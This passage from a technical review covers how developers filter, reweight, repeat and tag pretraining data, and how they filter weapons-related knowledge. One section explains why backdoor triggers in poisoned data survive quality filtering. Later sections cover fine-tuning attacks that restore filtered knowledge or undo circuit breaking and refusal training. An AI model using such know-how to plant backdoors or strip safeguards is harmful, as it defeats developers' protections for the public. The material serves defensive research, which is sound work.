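where C is the number of operations used in training. Multiplying compute by 16 doubles the share to keep. The fit assumes that the developer chooses the best model size for each compute budget. On a second collection, DCLM-RefinedWeb, the best share grew more slowly, as 0.006 × C^0.14. The two formulas give these values:

| Training operations | Nemotron-CC | DCLM-RefinedWeb |
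|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% | 4% |
| 10^22 | 13% | 7% |
| 10^24 | 40% | 14% |

The largest models in the sweep used about 6 × 10^21 operations, so the values for 10^22 are extrapolated slightly beyond the data and those for 10^24 far beyond it. The power law must also fail at some point, because the Nemotron-CC formula would keep 189% of the data for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations. The researchers acknowledge that another kind of curve might fit better at extreme scales. Their evidence that larger runs need looser filters is good, but the formulas are a poor guide to how loose the filter for a frontier model should be.

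Extra compute also raises the best share less if the developer uses it to train on more data instead of training a larger model. With the model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters, the best share grew only as the number of training tokens to the power 0.13, so ten times as many tokens would raise it by about a third. A developer who trains a small model for a long time, so that it takes less compute to run, should therefore loosen the filter less than the main formula suggests.

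The BETR analysis assumed unlimited data, but a strict filter on a real collection leaves so few pages that training soon repeats them. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed ordinary web text with the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of pages as ranked by DCLM's classifier. They deliberately kept these sets small; the top 1% had 26 million tokens. The top 5% did best at first, but the top 10% did better after about 5 billion training tokens. By 30 billion tokens, the best loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%.

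Sedova and colleagues measured loss on the text used to train the classifier, which the highest-ranked pages should resemble most. This test favoured very strict filters, but they still did worse because the model had to train on the same pages too many times. The result is therefore strong evidence against very strict filters when data is limited.

### When unfiltered data wins

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* takes this trend to its limit and argues that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. The researchers drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. A filter that selected English text kept 28.2% of the tokens, one that removed repetitive text kept 45.3%, and one that required common English words kept 50.4%. The full RefinedWeb rules kept 13%, and the DCLM pipeline, which adds deduplication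 and a quality classifier, kept 2.1%.

They trained models on each version with different numbers of parameters and training steps, and compared the lowest loss each version could reach with a given amount of compute. The test text came from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a synthetic collection, so that the measure wasn't biased towards raw web pages. The unfiltered sample did worst at low compute, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually beat all five filtered versions. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, there was no sign that unfiltered data would ever beat the looser filters.

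The DCLM version may have done worse only because it was tiny, since 2.1% of such a small sample is about 14 million tokens. The researchers therefore also tested a DCLM version with 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The unfiltered sample still did better with a large enough model and enough training.

Adding artificial junk, either random strings of letters or extra web pages with their words shuffled, did surprisingly little harm. Both kinds raised the loss of small models, but adding shuffled pages eventually lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter model. The exception was when there were eight times as many shuffled tokens as ordinary ones, where the loss was still higher but the gap was closing. A large model can learn something from a shuffled page about France because "France" and "Paris" are still near each other.

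Larger unfiltered pools need more training to outperform their filtered versions. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the unfiltered 670-million-token sample, three over a sample of 2 billion tokens, and ten over a sample of 10 billion to do better than with RefinedWeb's filter. From such results, the researchers project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl pool would take about 10^30 operations to outperform training on the RefinedWeb version. That is some 2,000 times the compute they estimate for current frontier pretraining, about 5 × 10^26 operations.

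That projection extends results from 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger, and compares raw data with only one filter. It also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), synthetic data or later stages of training. The researchers expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited. For now, it makes more sense to loosen quality filters as models grow, and to test the looser settings, than to stop filtering.

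### Why the result doesn't extend to poison or dangerous knowledge

The junk in these experiments was useless or badly written, but it didn't teach the model a wrong response to a particular input. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* predicts that text that does teach wrong responses would do harm, such as enough pages stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen. It argues that such errors are rare in Common Crawl. In a small check on medical genetics questions, a language model found an average of 2.80 pages per question that supported the right answer and 0.23 that contradicted it.

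Rarity across the whole web offers little protection against a backdoor, as a simple model in the paper's appendix helps to show. It assumes that a trained model answers a question by taking a vote among similar training examples. Let P be the share of those examples with the right answer, a the share of wrong examples that the filter keeps, and b the share of right ones that it keeps. After filtering, the share with the right answer is

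P′ = P / (P + (1 − P) × a/b).

For an ordinary fact, P might be 0.99. A filter that removes 90% of wrong examples and no right ones then raises it to 0.999, which is hardly worth the effort. But a backdoor trigger is a phrase that appears almost only in poisoned documents, so P for a prompt containing it might be 0.01, even if poison is a tiny share of the dataset. The same filter raises P to only about 0.09, and the poisoned examples still win the vote. This model leaves out the minimum number of documents an attack needs, but it explains why poison can matter when ordinary errors don't.

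The paper's explanation for robustness to junk doesn't offer reassurance about backdoors either. It suggests that a large model can handle bad text in components that don't interfere with what it learns from good text. A backdoor works in much the same way, since the attacker wants the model to behave normally until the trigger appears. The tests measured average loss on ordinary text, and a backdoored model could do very well on that measure.

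Dangerous knowledge is a different case because the model learns something true. If a large model can extract useful information from shuffled pages, it can probably also learn dangerous facts from badly written ones. Lower loss on dangerous text means the model has learned it better, which the developer is trying to prevent. Developers therefore have to set a threshold for weapons knowledge by testing what the model can still do after filtering.

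## Reweighting, repeating and tagging data instead of dropping it

A developer with graded scores can use them to set how often an example appears in training, how much its loss counts, or what quality label accompanies it in the model's input, instead of dropping every example below a cutoff. Whether any of these works better than a cutoff depends on how an example's value changes as the model trains on it more times.

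### When a graded action beats a cut

Let p be the probability that an example is bad and r its repeat rate, the number of times the model trains on it. As before, suppose a clean example is worth 1 and a bad one costs 3. If both effects grow in proportion to r, the expected net value is

(1 − p)r − 3pr = (1 − 4p)r.

When p is below 0.25, every repeat adds the same benefit, so the best r is the highest one allowed, and when p is above 0.25, the best r is zero. No value in between does better, so a cutoff at 0.25 is optimal even though the score is graded. If the training budget is limited, the developer should still take the best examples first, at the highest repeat rate, until the budget runs out.

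But a model usually learns less from a page the second time. Suppose the value of a clean example is ln(1 + r) instead of r, while the harm from a bad one still grows in proportion to r. The net value is then

(1 − p) ln(1 + r) − 3pr.

It is highest where a small increase in r adds as much value as harm, which means (1 − p)/(1 + r) = 3p, or

r = (1 − p)/(3p) − 1.

| Probability of being bad | Best repeat rate | Net value at that rate | Net value if seen once |
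|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.33 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.23 |

The threshold is still 0.25, because the first small amount of training on a page has the same value under both assumptions. Below the threshold, the best repeat rate now depends on p. A page with p = 0.2 is slightly useful at a third of normal weight but slightly harmful at full weight, so a developer who can only use each page once or not at all should set a stricter threshold of about 0.19.

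The formula gives an unlimited repeat rate to a page that is certain to be clean, but each repeat uses training budget that could go to another page. With a penalty of λ per repeat, the best rate becomes (1 − p)/(3p + λ) − 1. If λ = 0.3, the model should see a certainly clean page 2.33 times on average and a page with p = 0.1 0.5 times, and the threshold falls to 0.175. The logarithm is only an illustration, and developers have to find the real curve by training models.

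### Sampling pages by score

Graded filtering of web text began with random sampling, in which a page's score sets its chance of being kept. GPT-3's rule was to keep a page with score s with probability (2 − s)^(−α). If α is 9, the probability is 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0. The kept pages all count equally in training. The training data still includes a few pages of the kinds that the classifier scores low, which offers some protection if those scores are wrong.

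DSIR, a method from 2023, uses importance resampling to make the selected pages resemble a target collection. It estimates how probable each page is in the target and in the raw data, and samples pages in proportion to

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_raw(x).

A page that is twice as common in the target as in the raw data gets a weight of 2. Multiplying the raw distribution by these weights gives p_target, so the sample should match the target. But matching the target isn't always best for the model. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a classifier-based cut gave better test results with one of the trusted sets.

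QuRating, from 2024, samples pages with a probability proportional to

exp(s_i / τ),

where s_i is the page's quality rating and τ is a constant called the temperature. The ratings come from a judge that compares pages in pairs. If the judge prefers page A to page B nine times out of ten, their ratings differ by ln 9. With τ = 1, A is then nine times as likely as B to be the next page drawn, and with τ = 2 it is three times as likely. A temperature near zero gives almost the same result as keeping the top-rated pages, and a very high one ignores quality.

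Both methods depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. If every score doubled, the top 10% would stay the same, but temperature sampling would favour the best pages more strongly, as if the developer had halved τ. A developer who replaces the scorer therefore has to choose a new temperature, even if the new scorer ranks the pages identically.

### Repeat-rate curves

To train a model on the best pages more than once, a developer can sort pages into quality tiers and give each tier its own repeat rate. On a graph of repeat rate against quality percentile, a quality cutoff is a single step, while a graded schedule rises with quality. The average height of the curve is the amount of training text as a multiple of the original collection.

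For each of 24 topics, Olmo 3's developers drew a curve that set how often to repeat a page according to its quality. They based the curve's average height on the planned length of training and the topic's share of it, and capped the repeat rate at seven based on experiments. In one example, the curve drops the lowest 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. They report that such curves gave better results than a plain quality cut when good data was limited.

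If the training budget is fixed, a graded schedule that repeats good pages can use fewer distinct pages than a plain cut, because the repeats leave less room for others. Suppose a developer wants 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion. A plain cut takes the top 25% once. A graded schedule might use the top 5% twice, which takes 100 billion tokens and leaves room for the next 15% once, so the model sees only the top 20% of the pool.

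The *Beam Model Technical Report* separately tests which pages to keep and how often to repeat them. Its developers ranked English web pages with their own classifier and divided them into twenty tiers, each with 5% of the tokens. They first kept the top N tiers and sampled evenly from them, repeating pages more when N was small so that the amount of training stayed the same. The best N was three for the smallest models tested and six for the largest.

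The developers kept nine tiers because the final run was much larger than any of these tests. They extrapolated from the trend and didn't measure whether nine was better than six or twelve at full scale. Their choice is consistent with the BETR results, in which the best share of data to keep also grew with compute.

The developers then kept the nine tiers fixed and compared several schedules for repeating them. In the best schedule, the number of repeats falls exponentially from about two for the top tier and averages about 1.5. This schedule was roughly 10% more compute-efficient than sampling the nine tiers evenly. Because the classifier, the tiers and the amount of training were the same, this is good evidence that a graded action can help. The gain is above the 5% that the developers attribute to noise, but it may be slightly inflated because they picked the best of several schedules.

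The schedule mattered less than the ranking, since Beam's classifier had brought a 35% gain over DCLM's. A developer with a poor classifier would probably gain more by improving it than by adjusting repeat rates.

Beam's developers also dropped most of their data before they applied the graded schedule. After removing near-duplicates, they had about 47 trillion tokens of English web text. Hand-written rules removed 68% of that, and the classifier cut removed 55% of the rest, leaving 6.7 trillion tokens, or about 14% of the deduplicated text.

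### Limits on repeating data

Repeating data eventually stops helping and can make a model worse, as it did with the smallest sets in the experiments by Sedova and colleagues. No single limit is always safe, because the best repetition rate also depends on what other data is available. Beam's final mixture used English web text 1.51 times on average, science and technical text 2.11 times, code 2.32 times and web text in other languages 0.71 times.

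Small test runs can hide the harm from repetition. Suppose the final run will train on 8 trillion tokens from a set of 4 trillion, using each page twice. A test run of 80 billion tokens on the same set would hardly repeat anything. The test would make a strict filter look better than it should, because the filter would still leave enough good pages for such a short run.

Beam's developers avoid this problem by shrinking the data along with the training run, a procedure they call data-limited subsampling. In this example, the test run would draw on a random 40 billion tokens and also use each page twice. This keeps the number of passes the same, but small and large models may still respond differently to repetition.

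### Loss weights

A developer can also leave the repeat rate alone and change how much each example counts. During training, the model adjusts its parameters to reduce its loss. If example i has loss ℓ_i and sample weight w_i, the quantity to reduce is

Σ w_i ℓ_i / Σ w_i.

Giving an example a weight of 2 has roughly the same effect as showing it twice. But a low weight doesn't save computation. The model still has to process a page with a weight of 0.1 in full, whereas with a repeat rate of 0.1 it skips the page nine times out of ten. Weights are therefore less attractive for pretraining on web text, where pages are plentiful and compute is the main limit.

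Weights are more useful for small datasets and for examples whose quality varies within them. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply weights to recordings of people operating a simulated robot arm. They use the recordings to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Operators sometimes hesitate or take detours, so parts of a successful recording can still be poor examples.

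They measure the change in progress towards the goal, Δ, over ten frames of the recording, and weight the loss at each step by

w = min(exp(10Δ), 2).

A step with no progress gets a weight of 1, and a step with Δ = −0.1 gets 0.37. The weight reaches its maximum of 2 when Δ is about 0.07. Without a maximum, a few steps of very fast progress could dominate training.

Very uneven weights have nearly the same effect as dropping the low-weight examples. If half of the examples have a weight of 2 and the other half 0.1, the first half supplies 95% of the total weight. The developer still uses compute to process the second half, but it has little influence on training.

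### How quality tags work

A quality tag lets the model train on poor examples without learning to imitate them by default. The developer adds a marker such as "high" or "low" to each example, trains on all of them, and includes "high" in the prompt when using the model. Suppose 60% of the pages that answer a certain question answer it badly. A model trained without tags may learn to answer badly about 60% of the time. With tags, it can learn that bad answers follow "low" and good ones follow "high", while still learning vocabulary and facts from both.

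Tagging only works if the tags separate good examples from bad ones and the model learns to use them. The model also still learns the poor material, which is a drawback if that material is dangerous and not just badly written.

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested tags on language models. A judge model scored each document from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, facts and efficiency, and gave it an overall score and a short critique. The researchers converted the overall score into one of five tags, from "low" to "high", and put the tag at the start of the document.

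In one experiment, a 7.5-billion-parameter model already trained on 95 billion tokens was trained on about 106 billion more. Only two synthetic collections, one of mathematics and one of code, were tagged, and they made up about 22% of the training text. The average score on eight tests was 53.1 with tagging, compared with 46.8 for ordinary training on the same mixture. For a model trained from scratch in the same way, tagging raised the average from 43.1 to 48.7.

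The result depended on the tag in the prompt. The table shows the average over the eight tests and the score on MBPP, a test of short programming tasks.

| Tag in the prompt | Average | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 52.1 |
| Low | 46.6 | 61.5 |
| Medium-low | 50.4 | 61.5 |
| Medium | 52.2 | 61.3 |
| Medium-high | 53.1 | 59.9 |
| High | 51.7 | 59.4 |

Without a tag in the prompt, the model did no better on average than one trained without tags. A developer who trains with tags therefore has to keep including them in prompts or find another way to make the model produce its best output by default.

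On MBPP, every tag helped, and "low" helped as much as any other. Since only the synthetic mathematics and code had tags, any tag may have prompted the model to write like those collections. A binary tag marking a document's source might have given the same improvement. The average over all eight tests is better evidence for graded tags, because it rises by 6.5 points from "low" to "medium-high".

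A lower tag sometimes worked better than the highest one. When Cui and colleagues trained the model on SwallowCode, a code collection, it scored 44.8 on HumanEval, another programming test, with the "medium-low" tag and 36.0 with the "high" tag. Only about 3.5% of the collection had the top grade, and the judge's criteria were designed for general text. Its grades may have depended more on whether code was conventional and polished than on whether it was correct.

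Tags can also change the model's style in ways that affect its test scores. In the original version of MBPP, the tests call each function by a particular name. With the "high" tag, the model used a different, usually more descriptive name in 58% of its answers, and almost all of those answers failed. The researchers therefore added the expected function name to the prompt, and the table above shows results for this version.

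Tagged training was also better than ordinary training in most tests of a larger model that had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens, but neither always improved on the starting model. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model scored 92.1 before the extra training on mathematics, 87.5 after tagged training and 78.3 after ordinary training.

### Finer tags and written critiques

Documents that have already passed a strict filter tend to get similar scores, so tags based on those scores carry little information. For one set of instruction examples, Cui and colleagues had the judge compare documents in pairs, with seven comparisons per document. They fitted ratings to the results and used them to divide the documents into five tiers. The average test score was 43.7 with ordinary training, 45.4 with tags from separate scores and 46.1 with tags from comparisons. The small gain over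 separate scores came from ranking the documents more carefully while keeping the same five tags.

A written critique can carry more information than any of these tags. Replacing the tags with the judge's critiques raised the average score on the eight tests from 53.1 to 55.7, although the score on one mathematics test fell by 5.1 points. The researchers tried 50 critiques as prompts and used the same eight tests to choose the best one.

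That search may account for the advantage of critiques over tags. An ordinary model trained without critiques or tags rose from 46.8 to 49.6 when the researchers could choose from the critiques instead of the five tags. This 2.8-point increase is slightly larger than the 2.6-point advantage. The critique-trained model still scored 6.1 points higher than the ordinary model under the same search, so the evidence that some kind of quality label helps is stronger than the evidence that critiques are better than tags.

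### Tags compared with filtering

Most of these experiments compare tagged data with the same data untagged, so they don't show whether tagging is better than dropping the poor documents. Cui and colleagues addressed that question by training on the top one, two or three quality tiers of a mathematics collection. They trained for one, two, four and eight passes over each set and compared the results at equal total computation.

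Keeping more tiers gave better results, and the advantage grew with compute. When the model trained on only the top tier, scores on both mathematics tests began to fall after about 10^21 operations, probably because the model was repeating the same small amount of text too many times. The researchers conclude that tagging the full range of data is better than filtering it.

The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. All three versions had tagged documents, and none included the bottom two tiers. The experiment shows that a cut can be too strict when the model trains on the same data many times, but not that tags are needed to benefit from a looser cut. An untagged model trained on the top three tiers might have done just as well.

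Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *LACON*, using image generators. They scored 110 million pictures for aesthetic quality, watermarks, sharpness, detail and brightness. They then trained the same 1.6-billion-parameter generator on filtered, unfiltered and tagged data, with the same amount of training each time. GenEval tests whether pictures match their prompts, and higher scores are better. FID measures how much generated pictures differ from a reference set, and lower scores are better.

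| Training data | GenEval | FID |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% of pictures, no tags | 58.3 | 14.0 |
| About 65% of pictures, no tags | 68.0 | 13.1 |
| All pictures, no tags | 67.0 | 13.5 |
| All pictures with tags, standard guidance | 70.9 | 12.0 |
| All pictures with tags, stronger guidance | 71.6 | 11.2 |

Tagging beat the 65% filter, which was the best of the five filters that Liang and colleagues tried. It also won with a smaller generator and with generators that build a picture piece by piece. The strict filter probably did badly partly because of repetition. Training used about 307 million pictures, counting repeats, which is nearly three passes over the full collection but about 56 passes over the 5% that the strict filter kept.

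The stronger guidance takes more computation during generation. Each step combines seven predictions: one without the prompt, one with it, and one for each of the five quality scores. Standard guidance needs only two. Even with standard guidance, the tagged model beat the best filter, so the extra computation doesn't explain its whole advantage.

The comparison did not include a model trained on filtered pictures with tags. Tagging the full collection raised the GenEval score from 67.0 to 70.9, but tags might have helped as much or more on the best 65%. The results therefore favour tagging everything over filtering without tags, but they don't show whether a developer should do both.

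The same research offers a rare test of how much detail a quality label needs. One version sorted each score into bins and gave the model one learned marker per bin. LACON's usual version mixes the markers of nearby points on the scale. For aesthetic quality, the points are at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, and the weight of point p_i for a score s is proportional to

exp(−(s − p_i)² / (2σ²)),

where σ is half the distance between neighbouring points. With bins, scores of 5.1 and 5.9 get the same marker, while 4.9 and 5.1 get different ones. In the smooth version, 4.9 gives 59% of the weight to the point at 4.5 and 39% to the point at 5.5, and 5.1 reverses those shares.

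The smooth version scored 71.6 on GenEval and 11.2 on FID, compared with 69.8 and 12.4 for the binned version. This suggests the model can use differences within a bin. But the smooth version's scores were measured with stronger guidance, so the comparison is fair only if the binned version used it too.

### Weighting, filtering and tagging in robot models

Yan and colleagues compared all three actions directly. They trained three robot models, π0.5, SmolVLA and X-VLA, on 5,000 recordings, then fine-tuned them on 354 recordings of 24 target tasks. For each model, every comparison used the same starting point, amount of training and test layouts. Each version attempted each task 50 times.

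Filtering kept the best half of the data and repeated it to keep the amount of training the same. Tagging kept all the data and added a quality tag from 1 to 5 to the instruction. The researchers scored either whole recordings, called episodes, or stretches of about ten frames. They also tried two measures of progress, one of which scored reaching for the object separately from handling it.

With this measure, tagging whole episodes gave the following results. The last column shows the average relative gain over three training runs, with its standard deviation.

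| Model | Success, plain training | Success, tagged | Relative gain, one run | Relative gain, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | 1.0% | 3.9% ± 5.8 |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | 73.8% | 23.4% ± 45.4 |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | 8.1% | 5.6% ± 5.4 |

SmolVLA's 73.8% gain is less than four percentage points in absolute terms. The relative gain is large because SmolVLA rarely succeeded without tags. The average gain over three runs is much smaller. Across the nine pairs of runs, tagging did better in six, worse in two and the same in one. These results are weak evidence that tagging helps and give little indication of how much.

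Part of the gain may not come from the quality labels. The tagged models also had tag 5 in every fine-tuning example and every test, while the other models had no tags there. When the researchers added tag 5 at both stages to models with plain pretraining, X-VLA's success rose by 1.75 points, compared with 2.08 points for tagged pretraining and the later tags together. A tag that is always 5 carries no information about quality, so most of X-VLA's gain in that run might have come from the change in format. For SmolVLA, the later tags alone added only 0.83 of the 3.75 points.

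The best action also varied by model. SmolVLA did best with tagging, and π0.5 did about equally well with tagging and weighting. X-VLA did better with filtering than with tagging in all four combinations of progress measure and label length. These rankings come from one training run per version, so some could change with more runs.

The choice of score could matter as much as the choice of what to do with the scored data. With one progress measure, keeping the best-scoring short stretches gave X-VLA a success rate 2.58 points higher than keeping a random half, but with the other measure the rate was 3.00 points lower. A developer who tested only the second measure might have wrongly concluded that filtering was a bad idea.

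Tags tended to work better when applied to whole episodes, and filters when applied to short stretches. A filter on short stretches can keep the good parts of a clumsy recording, while a single tag for a whole episode gives the model a consistent signal. The pattern did not always hold, and for π0.5 the averages over three runs showed the reverse.

The researchers also tested π0.5 on a real robot arm, with ten tasks and 240 attempts per version. Pretraining on simulated recordings raised the success rate from 9.6% to 31.7%. Adding quality tags raised it to 32.5%, which is two more successes.

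## Filtering out harmful knowledge

A developer may want a model that can teach virology but can't help anyone build a weapon. Pages about the two subjects often resemble each other, and misclassifying them does more harm than a quality filter's mistakes. A laboratory protocol that gets through may teach the model what the filter was meant to keep out, while a overlooked spam page only wastes a little training compute. But a filter that is too strict removes biology and chemistry that students and doctors need.

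The recall a filter needs depends partly on how many documents contain a fact. If ten documents contain it and the filter catches each one independently with 90% probability, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With 99% recall, the chance falls to about 10%, but if 1,000 documents contain the fact, about ten still get through.

It is less clear how many harmful examples a filter can miss before a model learns from them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites GPT-2, which learned some basic French from short French passages in English documents, and warns that larger models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples a filter misses.

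### Removing weapons documents

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers scored every document in a pretraining dataset for harmfulness, removed those that scored above a threshold, and trained models from scratch on the rest.

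The researchers had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they generated some. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmful questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, and another answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. On these documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harmful content reached an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the small model scored it.

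Adding Claude as a second step made the filter worse. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the generated ones. If the second step could only clear documents that the small model had flagged, it would also have lowered recall.

Filtering with the small model alone, at a threshold of 0.939, lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples, and the filter caused no significant loss on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, or MMLU's chemistry and biology questions.

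Chen and colleagues also plotted results for other thresholds. Performance on four of the five harmless measures held up across the range, while mathematics was noisy, with losses at some thresholds and gains at others. When they compared filters, they found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the harmful knowledge they were targeting.

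A developer can't judge how cautious a filter is from its threshold alone. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, the cost rule would imply that a threshold of 0.939 treats losing a harmless document as about 15 times as bad as keeping a harmful one, which would seem lenient for such a dangerous subject. But suppose, for illustration, that the classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, and only 0.1% of the real data was harmful. A score of 0.939 would then mean a probability of about 1.5%, and the same threshold would treat keeping a harmful document as about 65 times as bad as losing a harmless one.

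### Resistance to relearning

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the missing knowledge back in, so the effect of filtering has to withstand further training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, using biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

The filtering pipeline starts with a list of terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the target subject. Documents with at least two of these terms go to a classifier, which removes those whose estimated probability of being unsafe is above a threshold. The other documents, 91.58% of the pretraining set, stay in the data without further checks. Because the classifier, which uses more computation than the term search, processed only the remaining 8.42%, filtering took less than 1% of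 the computation used for training.

The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more high-quality and specialist material. The main experiments used the classifier only in this later stage, and only for the weaker of two filters:

| Filter | Web text | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Word list alone removes 8.42% of documents | Word list alone removes 9.36% |
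| Weak | Word list alone removes 8.42% of documents | Word list and classifier remove 4.96% |

In the later stage, the classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents the word list had flagged. For most of the training data, however, both filters used a binary label and a binary action.

This crude filtering worked well. The filtered models scored at about chance on the biology questions from WMDP when they had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss of ability outside biology. They deliberately accepted more false positives, where the filter removes harmless text, to reduce the number of misses.

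Standard multiple-choice questions can hide part of the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Chen and colleagues also used WMDP, so some of the 5.8 points that remained above chance in their experiment may have come from such shortcuts rather than knowledge.

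O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning their models on the 24,453 documents in two passes. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times the fine-tuning that earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

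This protection is limited. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on biology questions when they received a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by giving trusted users a model with access to a restricted library.

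O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude rewrite the dangerous documents, replacing true information with false, and mixed the rewritten versions into the later stage of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the harmful questions. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Filtering tokens and lowering the threshold

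A document filter has to keep or drop a whole document even if only one paragraph is dangerous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* filters individual tokens instead, so a binary decision about each token results in graded filtering of the document. If 5% of a document's tokens are flagged, the model can still learn from the other 95%.

The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The goal was to filter it out while preserving related subjects such as biology. One version of the filtering, called loss masking, leaves the flagged tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other, called removal, also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

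For models of 521 million parameters, the researchers varied the filters' threshold to flag between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did. The advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 as much compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

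Errors in the labels did a lot of damage. The researchers took the output of their best classifier, which agreed with the reference labels on about 89% of tokens, and flipped some of its labels at random. Flipping 10% of them raises the error rate from 11% to

1 − 0.89 × 0.9 − 0.11 × 0.1 = 18.8%.

Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, while further increases mattered less once the error rate was already high.

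A developer with graded scores can compensate by lowering the threshold. Suppose the lower threshold raises recall from 80% to 99% but also raises the false-positive rate from 2% to 50%. The share of harmful tokens that remain in the data falls from 20% to 1%, a factor of 20, while the share of harmless tokens that remain falls from 98% to 50%, a factor of about two. A larger model trained with more compute may learn enough from the remaining harmless text, but it has very little harmful text to learn from.

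The experiments support this reasoning. As the researchers flagged more tokens, larger models came closer to the best available combination of poor medical ability and good general ability. But at any given size, stricter filtering also made the models worse at everything else.

The paper concludes that a weak classifier can filter well if its threshold is low and the developer has enough compute. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment varied the threshold of the best classifier, not a weak one. If a weak classifier gives some dangerous tokens very low scores, the developer may have to remove almost all the data to catch them.

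Filtering tokens well may not require much more detailed labels. Classifiers trained on document or sentence labels, with each token given the label of its document or sentence, were only slightly worse at filtering tokens. Larger token classifiers also improved on labels from a small, weak classifier, but larger document classifiers didn't.

### Scores that choose between several treatments

Removing every harmful document from training data can have an unwanted effect on a model's behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They kept text scoring 0, rewrote text scoring 1 to 3 to explain its context and risks, and turned text scoring 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They also rewrote these refusals as educational articles about ethics.

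Two classifiers scored each document, and the filter used the higher score. If each classifier independently found 80% of harmful documents and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, this rule would find 96% of harmful documents and wrongly flag about 10% of harmless ones. Like lowering the threshold, using the higher score increases recall but reduces precision.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusal training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the fine-tuning.

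| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with articles about ethics | 23.0% |
| The same, with harmfulness tags used during generation | 8.3% |

The paper's text gives 20.0% instead of 23.0% for the version with articles about ethics, but its charts give 23.0%.

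For the last version, Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random positions in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length. When the trained model generates an answer, a search procedure discards the half of candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Adding the markers only during later fine-tuning worked much less well, with a success rate of about 30%.

The graded score was useful because it separated text to rewrite from text to turn into refusals, which a yes/no label couldn't have done. But the experiments don't include a version that treated all harmful text alike, so they don't show how much the distinction helped.

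Maini and colleagues conclude that a model must see some harmful material to learn how to respond to it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true of propensities, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, but not of knowledge. A model can be rude without knowing any particular fact, but to describe a technical procedure it needs precise information, which usually comes from a small number of documents. This is still speculative, but it would explain why filtering worked for biology and failed here.

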